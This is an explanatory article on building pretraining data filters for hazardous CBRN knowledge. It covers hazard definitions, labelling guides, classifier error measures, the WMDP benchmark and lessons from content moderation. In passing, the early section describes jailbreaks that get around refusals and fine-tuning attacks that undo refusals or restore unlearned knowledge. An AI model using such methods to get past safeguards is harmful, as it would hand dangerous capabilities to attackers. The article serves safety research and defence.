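# Turning a written definition of hazardous knowledge into a working data filter

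## What a hazard filter does and how its errors are counted

A hazard filter removes text about dangerous subjects from a language model's training data. The developer wants the model to lack certain knowledge, most often knowledge that would help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, but to stay useful for everything else. The developer starts with a hazard definition, a written statement of what knowledge to keep out of the model. Most of the remaining work is turning that definition into a procedure that a computer can apply to hundreds of millions of documents, nearly all of which no person will read.

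Developers have published little about how they do this. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 post about its own filter, the research group EleutherAI complains that some companies report filtering for safety but none explain their method, how much text they removed or how it affected the model. Two papers from the same year give more detail. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the paper behind the post of the same name, and *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is from the AI company Anthropic.

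### Why remove text before training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. The developer runs a very large collection of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to better predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Many developers then add a shorter stage called annealing, or midtraining, in which they reset the learning rate and raise the share of high-quality and specialised text. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, trained on 500 billion tokens of general text and then 50 billion tokens of annealing text. A filter has to cover both stages, because a paper removed from the first can reappear in the specialised text of the second.

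Filtering at this point is laborious, and developers have easier options later. They can train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around refusals. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can also undo the refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of text. Another option is unlearning, a further round of training that weakens the model's knowledge of one subject. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it cut accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. It also cut accuracy on an ordinary virology exam from 52.4% to 25.9%, so the model lost harmless knowledge of the subject too. When they fine-tuned a closely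 related model on the cybersecurity text it had unlearned, the lost performance returned.

Li and colleagues doubted that filtering would do better, because an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this and found that their filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, whereas earlier safeguards tended to fail within several hundred steps. EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness because the models did learn something from the attack, and it does not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited supply of good data. Filtering also does little about hazardous text that a user pastes into the prompt. When given the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

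Filter errors are also harder to fix than errors in a refusal policy, which a developer can correct by retraining the refusals. If a developer finds that the filter did not match its definition, they have to pretrain the model again or accept the result.

### From intention to model

A chain of steps connects the developer's intention to the finished model's abilities: the hazard definition, the labelling guide, the labels, the filtering tool, its threshold, and the removed text. Each step can shift the boundary between what the filter removes and what it keeps.

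Suppose a developer wants to deny novices any uplift towards making a more contagious virus. Uplift is the added ability to cause harm that someone gets from a text. The developer's hazard definition is "methods for making a virus spread more easily between mammals". This already differs from the intention, because it covers textbook principles that give nobody any uplift and omits advice on getting dangerous genetic material past a supplier's checks, which might give a lot.

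The next step is to write a labelling guide, which restates the definition as instructions that an annotator or a model can apply to one document. Uplift depends on what the reader already knew, so an annotator cannot see it in the document, and the guide substitutes something visible, such as "describes laboratory steps". Under that criterion, a review article that gathers twenty published findings but contains no protocol counts as harmless, even if it provides uplift. Annotators then label documents and sometimes disagree, for example over a paper that cites its protocol but does not print it. The final labels are the only version of the boundary that the tool receives.

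The tool learns whatever separates the two groups of labelled examples, which may be the danger or may be the vocabulary of virology. Most tools give each document a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a text is removed. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the same tool remove more texts. The content of a removed document may still be in the corpus as a translation or summary. The trained model may also piece together a missing fact from texts the filter kept, or lose harmless facts that appeared only in texts the filter removed.

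Fidelity is how closely a filter's decisions match those its written definition calls for. If a model trained on the filtered data lacks hazardous knowledge, that is only weak evidence of fidelity. For example, a model trained on data from which a filter had deleted every biology paper would know very little about bioweapons, but almost no definition of hazardous knowledge would call for deleting all those papers.

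### The tools and what they cost

The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases whose presence flags a document. Checking documents against it requires only a text search, which runs on ordinary processors and can be split across many machines. EleutherAI's list has about 6,000 terms, and a document must contain at least two of them to be flagged; around 90% of documents pass. A blocklist matches words regardless of context. In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the sentence "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens", which matches the same word on the list as a sentence about creating a pathogen.

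A classifier is a trained model that gives each text a score for belonging to the hazardous class. The developer trains it on seed documents, which are labelled examples of hazardous and harmless texts, and it can then tell the two apart if the examples show the difference. Chen and colleagues tried fastText, a simple program that works from words and pairs of words, and reported that it took orders of magnitude less computation than a small language model trained for the same job. A small language model can also be practical if it reads only part of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues sent theirs only the documents that the blocklist had flagged, and it used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that training the main model took.

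A model grader is a general-purpose language model that the developer prompts to judge documents against a rubric, which consists of written criteria and a scale. It stays closest to the written definition of all the tools, since a developer can change the boundary by editing a paragraph and needs no labelled examples to begin. Li and colleagues used one to rate passages about computer security from 0 to 10 for how much usable attack detail they contained, and accepted only those rated 9 or 10. Model graders are also by far the most expensive tool. Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the large model behind their best-scoring grader, too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so they scanned the corpus with a much smaller classifier.

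### Counting the errors

To measure a filter, someone has to judge a set of documents independently and compare those judgements with the filter's decisions. In an invented example, experts read 100 documents and find 10 of them hazardous under the definition.

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

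The eight harmless documents that the filter removed are false positives, and the two hazardous documents that it kept are false negatives. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, here 8 out of 16, or 50%. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, because the filter removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones.

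F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.62

The harmonic mean of precision and recall lies nearer to the lower of the two, so a filter that removed all 100 documents would have an F1 of only 0.18, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, can be high even when a filter catches no hazardous documents. The filter in the table classifies 90 of the 100 documents correctly, and so does a filter that removes nothing.

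F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not be what a developer wants. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered to reduce false negatives. EleutherAI reports that losing about a tenth of the training data did little harm on most benchmarks, and concludes that removing too little is probably the more common problem. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their measures of general ability. They did so because those subjects overlap with what they were filtering, but that overlap also makes them the subjects where harm from false positives would be most likely to appear.

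Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of the corpus that is truly hazardous. In the table it is 10%. Suppose the same filter, which removes 80% of hazardous documents and 8 of every 90 harmless ones, runs on a corpus where one document in 1,000 is hazardous. Out of 100,000 documents, it removes 80 of the 100 hazardous ones and 8,880 harmless ones. Recall is still 80%, but precision falls below 1%. An F1 score from a test set that is half hazardous is therefore a poor guide to how much harmless text the filter will remove in use.

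All these measures are calculated by taking the experts' judgements as correct. If the experts worked from a labelling guide that no longer matched the definition, a filter could reach perfect precision and recall while repeating the guide's errors.

### WMDP, the common yardstick

Publishing a collection of truly hazardous documents would make the hazardous knowledge public, so open research uses proxy knowledge, which is harmless but closely related to the hazardous kind. This usually comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. Researchers have used WMDP to build or test most published filters.

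WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (Older work may refer to the first release, which had 4,157 questions according to the launch announcement, Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, starting from accounts of how an attacker might proceed. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team dropped any that a specialist flagged as sensitive. The biology part covers dual-use virology, past bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics (rebuilding viruses from their genetic sequence), research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and ways access to pathogens could widen. A sample question in Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-to-run version of the test, asks which of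 four substances might make a bacterium more harmful.

Li and colleagues place these questions in the middle of three levels of knowledge. Green knowledge is general science, which a model should keep. Red knowledge is directly dangerous, and their example is a "cookbook" for smallpox. WMDP tests the yellow level, which is expert material that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of something red. Research on enhancing known pathogens, for example, is a precursor to developing new ones. Li and colleagues expect a model that lacks the yellow knowledge to lack much of the red as well. They have some evidence for this, because unlearning aimed at WMDP also removed knowledge tested by a private set of more hazardous biology questions.

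A low score on WMDP suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Random guessing scores 25%, and Chen and colleagues count only the score above that level when they report that their filter reduced hazardous capability by 33%. The full score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Some of the biology questions can also be guessed without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they reported results on subsets from which they had removed the easily guessed questions or the visible answer options.

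The questions come with "forget" collections of text that an unlearning method should erase and "retain" collections of related text that it should leave alone. The biology forget collection consists of 24,453 scientific papers, available to researchers who apply for access. The authors included the papers they had used to write WMDP questions, and nobody graded each paper for danger. The biology retain collection, about 60,000 papers by EleutherAI's count, is a sample of general biology papers from which the authors used keywords to exclude the topics of the questions. For cybersecurity, the authors searched the code-sharing site GitHub by keyword and filtered the results with the model grader and its 0-to-10 scale. This left a forget collection of about 1,000 passages, according to the listing in the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection.

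Li and colleagues made these materials for unlearning, and developers who reuse them in filters often end up building and testing the filter with the same source. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocklist terms from the biology forget papers, then tested their models with questions drawn from those papers. Chen and colleagues had a language model answer WMDP questions to produce the harmful examples on which they compared classifiers, and used WMDP again to test the trained models. A low score under these conditions is good evidence that the filter removed what WMDP covers, but it doesn't measure how closely that coverage matches a particular developer's definition of hazardous knowledge.

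## Rewriting the definition as instructions that can be applied

To apply the definition "information that would help someone build a biological weapon" to a document, an annotator first has to decide who "someone" is, how much detail amounts to help, and whether information counts if anyone can already look it up.

Whether a paper should be labelled hazardous depends on who might use it and what else is already known. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a would-be terrorist does, because the terrorist lacks the money, equipment or practical skill to use it. Conversely, a fact that is easy to rediscover gives little to a sophisticated group but may help an amateur past an obstacle. The paper also compares a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece is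 less hazardous when more of the other pieces are still unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. An annotator can't tell from a single paper how many of the other pieces are already known.

Specialists disagree even about famous cases. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Some experts thought the paper was simply dangerous, because smallpox is a related virus. Another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable. Others thought the paper was useful because it prompted work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues conclude that no "bright lines" separate harmful biological information from the rest. A labelling guide still needs a line, because the filter must either keep or remove each document.

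### The choices a guide has to make

The subject is the easiest thing to specify, since an annotator can recognise a topic without judging its danger, but neighbouring subjects are hard to separate. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an attempt to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford defined "medical" mostly by the topics of the medical exams they would use to test the models. Their definition includes symptoms and treatments, human physiology, virology, immunology, neurology and medical genetics. It excludes psychiatry, epidemiology and public health, pregnancy, cosmetic surgery, and non-medical genetics and biochemistry.

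The lists settle many cases that the word "medical" leaves open, although most people would call several of the excluded topics medicine. But they don't settle every case. An article about antidepressants matches both "treatments" on the first list and "psychiatry" on the second, and neither takes priority. The exam is also a lenient test of the filter because the boundary was built from the exam's topics, much as WMDP is a lenient test of filters built from its own papers.

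A guide can narrow the subject by requiring operational detail, such as steps, quantities or conditions that a reader could follow. *Watch the Weights* (2025) includes a short filtering prompt that attempts this. The prompt first instructs the model to look for content related to biosecurity, listing virology and genetics alongside bioweapons. It then exempts general educational content and directs the model towards detailed instructions and content that could enable harm. Finally, it instructs the model to answer "HARMFUL" if the text contains biosecurity or cybersecurity risks. A genetics textbook fits both the opening list and the exemption, and the final instruction doesn't make clear which applies.

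The author's intent is a poor criterion for technical knowledge, even though it often shows in the tone of a text, because a protocol written by a vaccine researcher is just as useful to an attacker as the same protocol on an extremist forum. The intended reader matters more, and a guide can specify one. O'Brien and colleagues quote a passage in which Anthropic worried about helping people with "basic STEM backgrounds" obtain CBRN weapons. An annotator can picture that person, although an annotator with a doctorate in virology may underestimate what a beginner would find new.

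The guide should not exempt information that is already public. A pretraining corpus consists largely of text from the public web, so the exemption would cover nearly everything. Lewis and colleagues suggest that highly hazardous information should add significantly to what is already widely available, but that test is better suited to a scientist deciding whether to publish. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a 2018 essay, gives another reason against the exemption: citing or linking to a dangerous detail that is already public makes it easier for everyone to reach.

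The guide also has to state what unit annotators are labelling, such as a sentence, a page or a whole book, and what to do when only part of it is hazardous. Mixed documents are common. In Rathi and Radford's corpus, the document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to their finer labelling. A rule to flag any document that contains hazardous material can remove a long textbook because of one paragraph, while a rule to judge documents by their main topic leaves that paragraph in the training data.

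### Three documents under two guides

Suppose an annotator has three documents about measles. The first, a news report on a school outbreak, mentions that the virus can linger in the air. The second, a textbook passage, explains how the virus infects cells. The third, the methods section of a vaccine study, describes how the laboratory grew the virus to test patients' blood against it.

Guide A reads, "Label a document hazardous if it deals with the biology or spread of a virus that infects people. If unsure, label it hazardous." Guide B reads, "Label a document hazardous if it gives steps that a reader could follow to grow or alter a virus that infects people. If unsure, label it harmless."

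| Document | Guide A | Guide B |
|---|---|---|
| News report | Hazardous (borderline) | Harmless |
| Textbook passage | Hazardous | Harmless |
| Methods section | Hazardous | Hazardous |

Both guides are plausible versions of "information that would help someone misuse a virus", yet they give different labels to two of the three documents. A small change to a document can also change its label. If the methods section cited its protocol instead of printing it, an annotator using guide B might be unsure, and would then label it harmless under the guide's last sentence. It would still be hazardous under guide A.

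A developer can look for such cases before paying any annotators. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses a language model to write short fictional scenarios that comply with one version of a policy and violate another. For a labelling guide, the equivalent would be to write documents that would get different labels under two readings of the same sentence in the guide.

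### How tie-breaking rules widen the definition

O'Brien and colleagues published part of the prompt that a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, used to label about 75,000 web documents for their filter. They redacted the list of hazardous categories but kept the rules for applying it. A document is hazardous if it matches any item on the list. The model must label borderline text hazardous, and it should also lean toward that label for technical text related to COVID.

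Under the single-match rule, every item on the list is another chance to flag a harmless document. If a list has ten items and each wrongly matches 2% of harmless documents, and if those errors are independent, the share of harmless documents that the list flags is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. Real categories overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it still grows as the list gets longer. A developer who adds an item to catch a rare danger may not notice this cost.

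The effect of the borderline rule depends on how many documents are borderline, and it can be larger than the effect of most changes to the definition. Suppose that out of 1,000 documents, 50 are clearly hazardous and 150 are borderline, and that experts with more time would find 30 of the borderline ones hazardous. Labelling all 150 hazardous gives 100% recall and 40% precision (80 out of 200). Labelling them all harmless gives 100% precision and about 63% recall (50 out of 80).

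The test also changes between the start and end of the prompt, from whether a document "contains" any of the listed items to whether the text "is related to" the listed categories. A newspaper article about a debate over virus research is related to the subject but may contain none of the hazardous knowledge.

There is a good argument for leaning towards removal. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. The rules also didn't lead the model to flag everything. It labelled about 11% of the documents hazardous, though all of them had already matched the blocklist. We can't tell how much the rules added without knowing how many of those were borderline.

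O'Brien and colleagues then trained their classifier partly on these labels. When they sampled the documents it had removed, they found an article on oil prices during the Omicron wave and an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. Neither is technical, so the COVID rule as written doesn't cover them, and the classifier's very low threshold may be why they were removed. It is hard to tell whether the labels or the threshold caused the removals, because the developer favoured removal in both. A safer design would give borderline documents their own label, so that the developer could decide later what to do with them without labelling everything again.

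### Separating discussion from promotion

Content filters for hate speech, pornography and self-harm have a similar difficulty, since a page on suicide prevention shares much of its vocabulary with a page that encourages suicide. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual two labels with three. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with the harm, "topical" pages discuss it neutrally, and "toxic" pages promote it or give harmful instructions. The labels cover five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm.

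The researchers built a test set from a million random web pages. They used GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, to pick out any page with even a remote connection to the harms, which left about 50,000, and then sampled from these across topics. Two in-house experts independently labelled the final 491 pages, then discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines.

Mendu and colleagues also wrote the taxonomy into a prompt for GPT-4o and compared its answers with the experts' labels. On toxic pages as a whole, the prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. Its F1 varied a lot by harm, at 0.88 for sexual content but only 0.67 for hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower score to pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. The prompt had most trouble with the distinction the taxonomy is meant to draw, between discussing a harm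 and promoting it.

The same instructions worked much worse with other models. The F1 for toxic pages fell from 0.83 with GPT-4o to 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash, 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B and 0.06 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the prompt on GPT-4o, so a drop was likely. Even so, the results with one model are weak evidence of how another will apply the same instructions.

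The middle category greatly affects how much text a filter removes. When Mendu and colleagues ran the prompt on a million pages sampled from each of three web collections, it labelled 3.9% of pages in FineWeb toxic and another 10.6% topical. A guide based on subject alone would remove more than three times as many FineWeb pages as one that removed only toxic pages. In C4 the figures were 2.1% and 6.8%, while in Common Crawl, the least filtered of the three, toxic pages slightly outnumbered topical ones.

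The taxonomy doesn't transfer directly to weapons knowledge. Its topical category for illegal activities includes tutorials on ethical hacking, presumably because their purpose is legitimate, but they can teach the same techniques as criminal ones. A developer filtering for biology could keep the three labels but would have to separate the top two by operational detail rather than purpose.

### Testing a guide by measuring agreement

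The first test of a guide is whether two people who apply it separately give the same labels. The simplest measure is the share of documents they agree on, but like accuracy, it can look high just because most documents are harmless. In the invented example below, two annotators label 100 documents.

| | B: hazardous | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hazardous | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| A: harmless | 10 | 75 | 85 |
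| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 80 documents, but mostly on the harmless ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. If each annotator labelled 15% of documents hazardous at random, they would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of documents. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that it could be:

κ = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22

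A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If the annotators had agreed on 12 of their 15 hazardous documents instead of 5, overall agreement would have risen only from 80% to 94%, but kappa would have risen to 0.76. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can also be used with more than two annotators and with missing labels. As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff advises against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67. The two experts in Mendu and colleagues' study reached 0.77.

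Low agreement often comes from the guide. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of the guidelines that language researchers gave to human evaluators, which found that 77% had at least one recurring flaw, such as an ambiguous definition, an unclear scale or an unaddressed edge case. A longer guide doesn't necessarily improve agreement. Across six labelling tasks in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), the task with by far the longest guide, at about 27,500 characters, also had the least agreement. At least four of five annotators chose the same label for only 45% of its items, compared with 61% to 90% for the other tasks. But that task also had much longer texts to label, and difficult tasks tend to get long guides.

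Annotators usually agree more after discussing their disagreements. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts checking medical claims agreed 69% of the time on one task, with a kappa of 0.52. Across the study's tasks, kappa rose by 0.11 to 0.17 between the first and second rounds, after the experts discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. Part of such a gain may come from an understanding that the two annotators now share but never wrote down. New annotators who have only the guide are a better test of it, and content moderators routinely revise their policies based on the resulting disagreements.

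In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used a written four-level scale of suicide risk to label 20 posts, and their agreement was high, with kappas of about 0.94 to 0.96. The paper claims only that clinicians other than the scale's author can understand it, since a single psychiatrist labelled the other 496 posts. High agreement also doesn't show that a guide matches the hazard definition, because annotators would agree almost perfectly on a rule to label every document containing the word *virus* hazardous.

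### When experts keep disagreeing

Reviewers can still disagree when they work from a careful definition. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four real student projects. They guided the reviewers through the US government's definition of "dual use research of concern", which covers research that someone could misapply, "with no, or only minor, modification", to pose a significant threat. The reviewers also answered detailed questions about harms and benefits before giving an overall rating from 1 to 5. Ratings for some projects covered four of the five points. When the reviewers were asked what share of current synthetic biology research had the potential to meet the definition, their answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

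The study was small, with 8 to 11 experts on each project, and Greene and colleagues chose projects that fell outside the official lists of dangerous agents and experiments. The experts would probably have agreed more on clear-cut cases. But a filter's labelling guide exists mainly for the unclear cases, and annotators would rarely spend as long on each one as these experts did.

Annotators who nearly agree can also make opposite filtering decisions. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of dual-use cyber risk, pairs of annotators chose the same risk band 52.5% of the time and were within one band 86.8% of the time. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was a respectable 0.65. But if a developer removes everything above a certain band, a one-band difference at that cutoff determines whether an item is kept or removed.

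If experts disagree at random, a developer can collect more labels for each document and take the majority or the average. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), at least two technical and two operational experts scored each attack plan. The study added another expert when scores differed by 3 or more points on an 11-point scale, then averaged all the scores.

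Averaging is less useful when experts apply different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts rated a language model's responses, and their agreement fell below Krippendorff's cut-off on every factor. They disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, and their disagreements followed from their different clinical approaches. An average of such ratings may match nobody's standard. Better wording may not help either. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) looked at posts that one model had labelled rude and another safe under the same policy. Annotators agreed in 60% of cases on which model had cited the better supporting rule, but in only 40% on which had made the better decision.

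When experts label hazardous knowledge differently, they may disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for useful science, which an annotator has no authority to settle. The developer can choose one standard and write it into the guide, or keep each expert's labels separate so that whoever sets the threshold can see which removals only some experts would support.

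## How content moderators turned written policies into classifiers

Social media platforms had to turn written definitions into decisions about millions of texts long before anyone filtered training data for weapons knowledge. They began with human reviewers, then trained classifiers to imitate the reviewers, and have recently started giving the written policy directly to a language model.

### From public standards to reviewers' decisions

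A platform's public standards are usually too broad for reviewers to apply consistently, so reviewers get narrower rules. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) explains that policy teams can weigh context but are slow, so they decide only a tiny fraction of cases, and frontline reviewers and classifiers decide the rest. Hundreds or thousands of reviewers have to reach the same decision about the same post, so platforms mostly don't let them use discretion. The policy team tries to write black-and-white rules for them instead, and these grow longer with each new edge case.

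Enforcement rules can take up far more space than the standards themselves. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 1,854 of the 26,298 words in Meta's policy describe the categories of content, while 21,288 give details of enforcement. Bluesky doesn't disclose the rules its human moderators follow, so the study used those of Hive, whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically. Extra rules may not help if the policy behind them is vague. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), which quotes people who work on moderation, warns that attempts to stay impartial can produce policies too ambiguous to apply consistently at scale.

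Platforms then trained classifiers on the reviewers' decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a classifier built this way "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the labelled examples.

Suppose a standard bans content that "encourages self-harm". The internal rule tells reviewers to remove any post that names a method, because they can spot a method in seconds. That rule covers a nurse's post about treating overdoses, but not a post that encourages self-harm without naming a method. Reviewers in a hurry also remove some posts that only mention pills. A classifier trained on their decisions may learn that the names of medicines predict removal and begin removing questions about prescriptions, which the platform never decided to ban.

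The labels also go out of date. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify, that platforms revise their guidelines but often find it impractical to relabel old data. A classifier may then learn from a mixture of old and new rules that matches neither version.

### OpenAI's 2022 classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of pipeline in unusual detail. OpenAI built the classifier to screen the inputs and outputs of its language models. The system is now outdated. Chakrabarti and colleagues list OpenAI's later moderation model as an adaptation of the much larger GPT-4o, and OpenAI also uses models that read its policies directly. But O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues still trained their hazard classifiers on labelled examples, so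 they faced many of the same problems.

The taxonomy had five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three had subcategories for severity, some of which covered harmless text. Under hate, for example, annotators could choose threats, derogatory stereotypes, neutral statements about a group, or hate speech that someone quotes to comment on it. Markov and colleagues found that subcategories like these could greatly reduce disagreement. The finished classifier gave each text eight scores, one for each main category and one for each of the three most severe subcategories.

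The team refined the labelling instructions in regular calibration sessions, where they reviewed borderline texts and cases in which outside annotators disagreed with OpenAI's own auditors. For each category, the auditors checked 10 texts that annotators had labelled undesired and 10 that the classifier had scored above 50%, then calculated F1 with their own labels as the correct ones. They used these samples because almost all the texts were harmless, so simple agreement on random texts would have been a poor check on the labels. The first 10 texts show false positives, and the second 10 give some idea of recall. The audit could overestimate recall, because a text that both the annotators and the classifier had missed would be in neither group.

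To find mislabelled training examples, the team split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They flagged any example where the model's prediction differed from the label. If auditors found that more than 30% of a sample of the flagged labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the flagged examples.

Examples of rare categories were the hardest to collect. Only 0.03% of randomly chosen user texts contained threatening hate speech, so an annotator would have to read 10,000 texts to find about three. Markov and colleagues used active learning, which uses the current classifier's scores to select the texts that annotators label next. They combined random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The random texts kept part of the training data representative of real use.

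They compared this with purely random selection over three rounds of about 2,000 texts each. With active learning, about 40% of the selected texts received at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% under random selection. The share containing threatening hate speech rose 22-fold, to 0.67%. For categories with almost no starting data, they generated the first examples with GPT-3, an earlier language model.

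They measured the finished classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They compared the classifier with Perspective, an existing tool from Google's Jigsaw unit.

| Test data | Category | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's labels | Hate | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| OpenAI's labels | Violence | 0.74 | 0.52 |
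| Jigsaw's labels | Threat | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Jigsaw's labels | Toxic | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In these categories and most others, each tool did better on data labelled under its own definitions. The comparison therefore partly measures how well the definitions match, and the two companies' categories match only roughly on Jigsaw's data. A developer who tests a hazard filter on someone else's labels will have the same problem.

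The source of the training texts mattered even more. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.06 for self-harm on real user text. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled examples of real user text raised it to 0.62.

Markov and colleagues also found that the classifier had learned shortcuts. It could label the phrase "all immigrants" as hate even with no other text, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. In another test, they deleted words from each training text for as long as its score stayed at 0.8 or above. This shortened the texts from an average of 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were actually unsafe, which they took as a good sign. That conclusion is reasonable for slurs and threats, but a 16-character fragment of a virology paper may contain little more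 than the name of a virus.

### Using GPT-4 to find unclear wording

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to improve a written policy before training a classifier. Policy experts first label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its label, look for ambiguous wording and clarify the policy. They repeat the process until they are satisfied. To handle large volumes of text, they can then train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels, a technique called distillation.

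OpenAI claimed that using GPT-4 for content moderation cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that in OpenAI's tests GPT-4 labelled content about as well as lightly trained moderators. Well-trained moderators did better in every area, though often by a small margin.

The loop takes few resources and makes experts look at specific sentences in the policy, but it only finds wording that leads the experts and GPT-4 to different labels. If a policy bans "instructions" and both treat a list of ingredients as allowed, their labels will match and the gap will remain. GPT-4 can also misapply a clear sentence, which the experts then rewrite to correct the mistake. If this happens often enough, the policy becomes tuned to one model. For example, the prompt that Mendu and colleagues tuned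 on GPT-4o worked much worse with other models.

Distillation also brings back the older problem, because the small model learns from labels rather than from the policy. O'Brien and colleagues' hazard classifier, trained partly on labels from Llama 3.3 70B, has the same problem.

### Models that read the policy as they classify

A platform can avoid this step by running a model that reads the policy every time it classifies a text. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for this purpose. The user supplies a policy and a text, and the model gives a decision and its reasoning. OpenAI had already built an internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model when its labels matched those of human experts.

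OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models received several policies at once and had to classify a text correctly under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b passed 46.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from. The test is strict, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would pass only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's reasoning may also be unreliable evidence of how it applied a policy, since the reasoning can include wording that doesn't reflect the policy supplied.

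Small choices of wording and layout matter more when a policy is used as a prompt. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 requests typed by users into a playlist generator and sorted by moderators into categories such as hate and self-harm. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same policies in several styles. Bullet points and sections worked best, and a wordy version worked worst. A version with different punctuation and a more concise version had almost identical accuracy, at about 79%, but gave different answers for some of the same requests, a difference that comparing average accuracy alone would not reveal.

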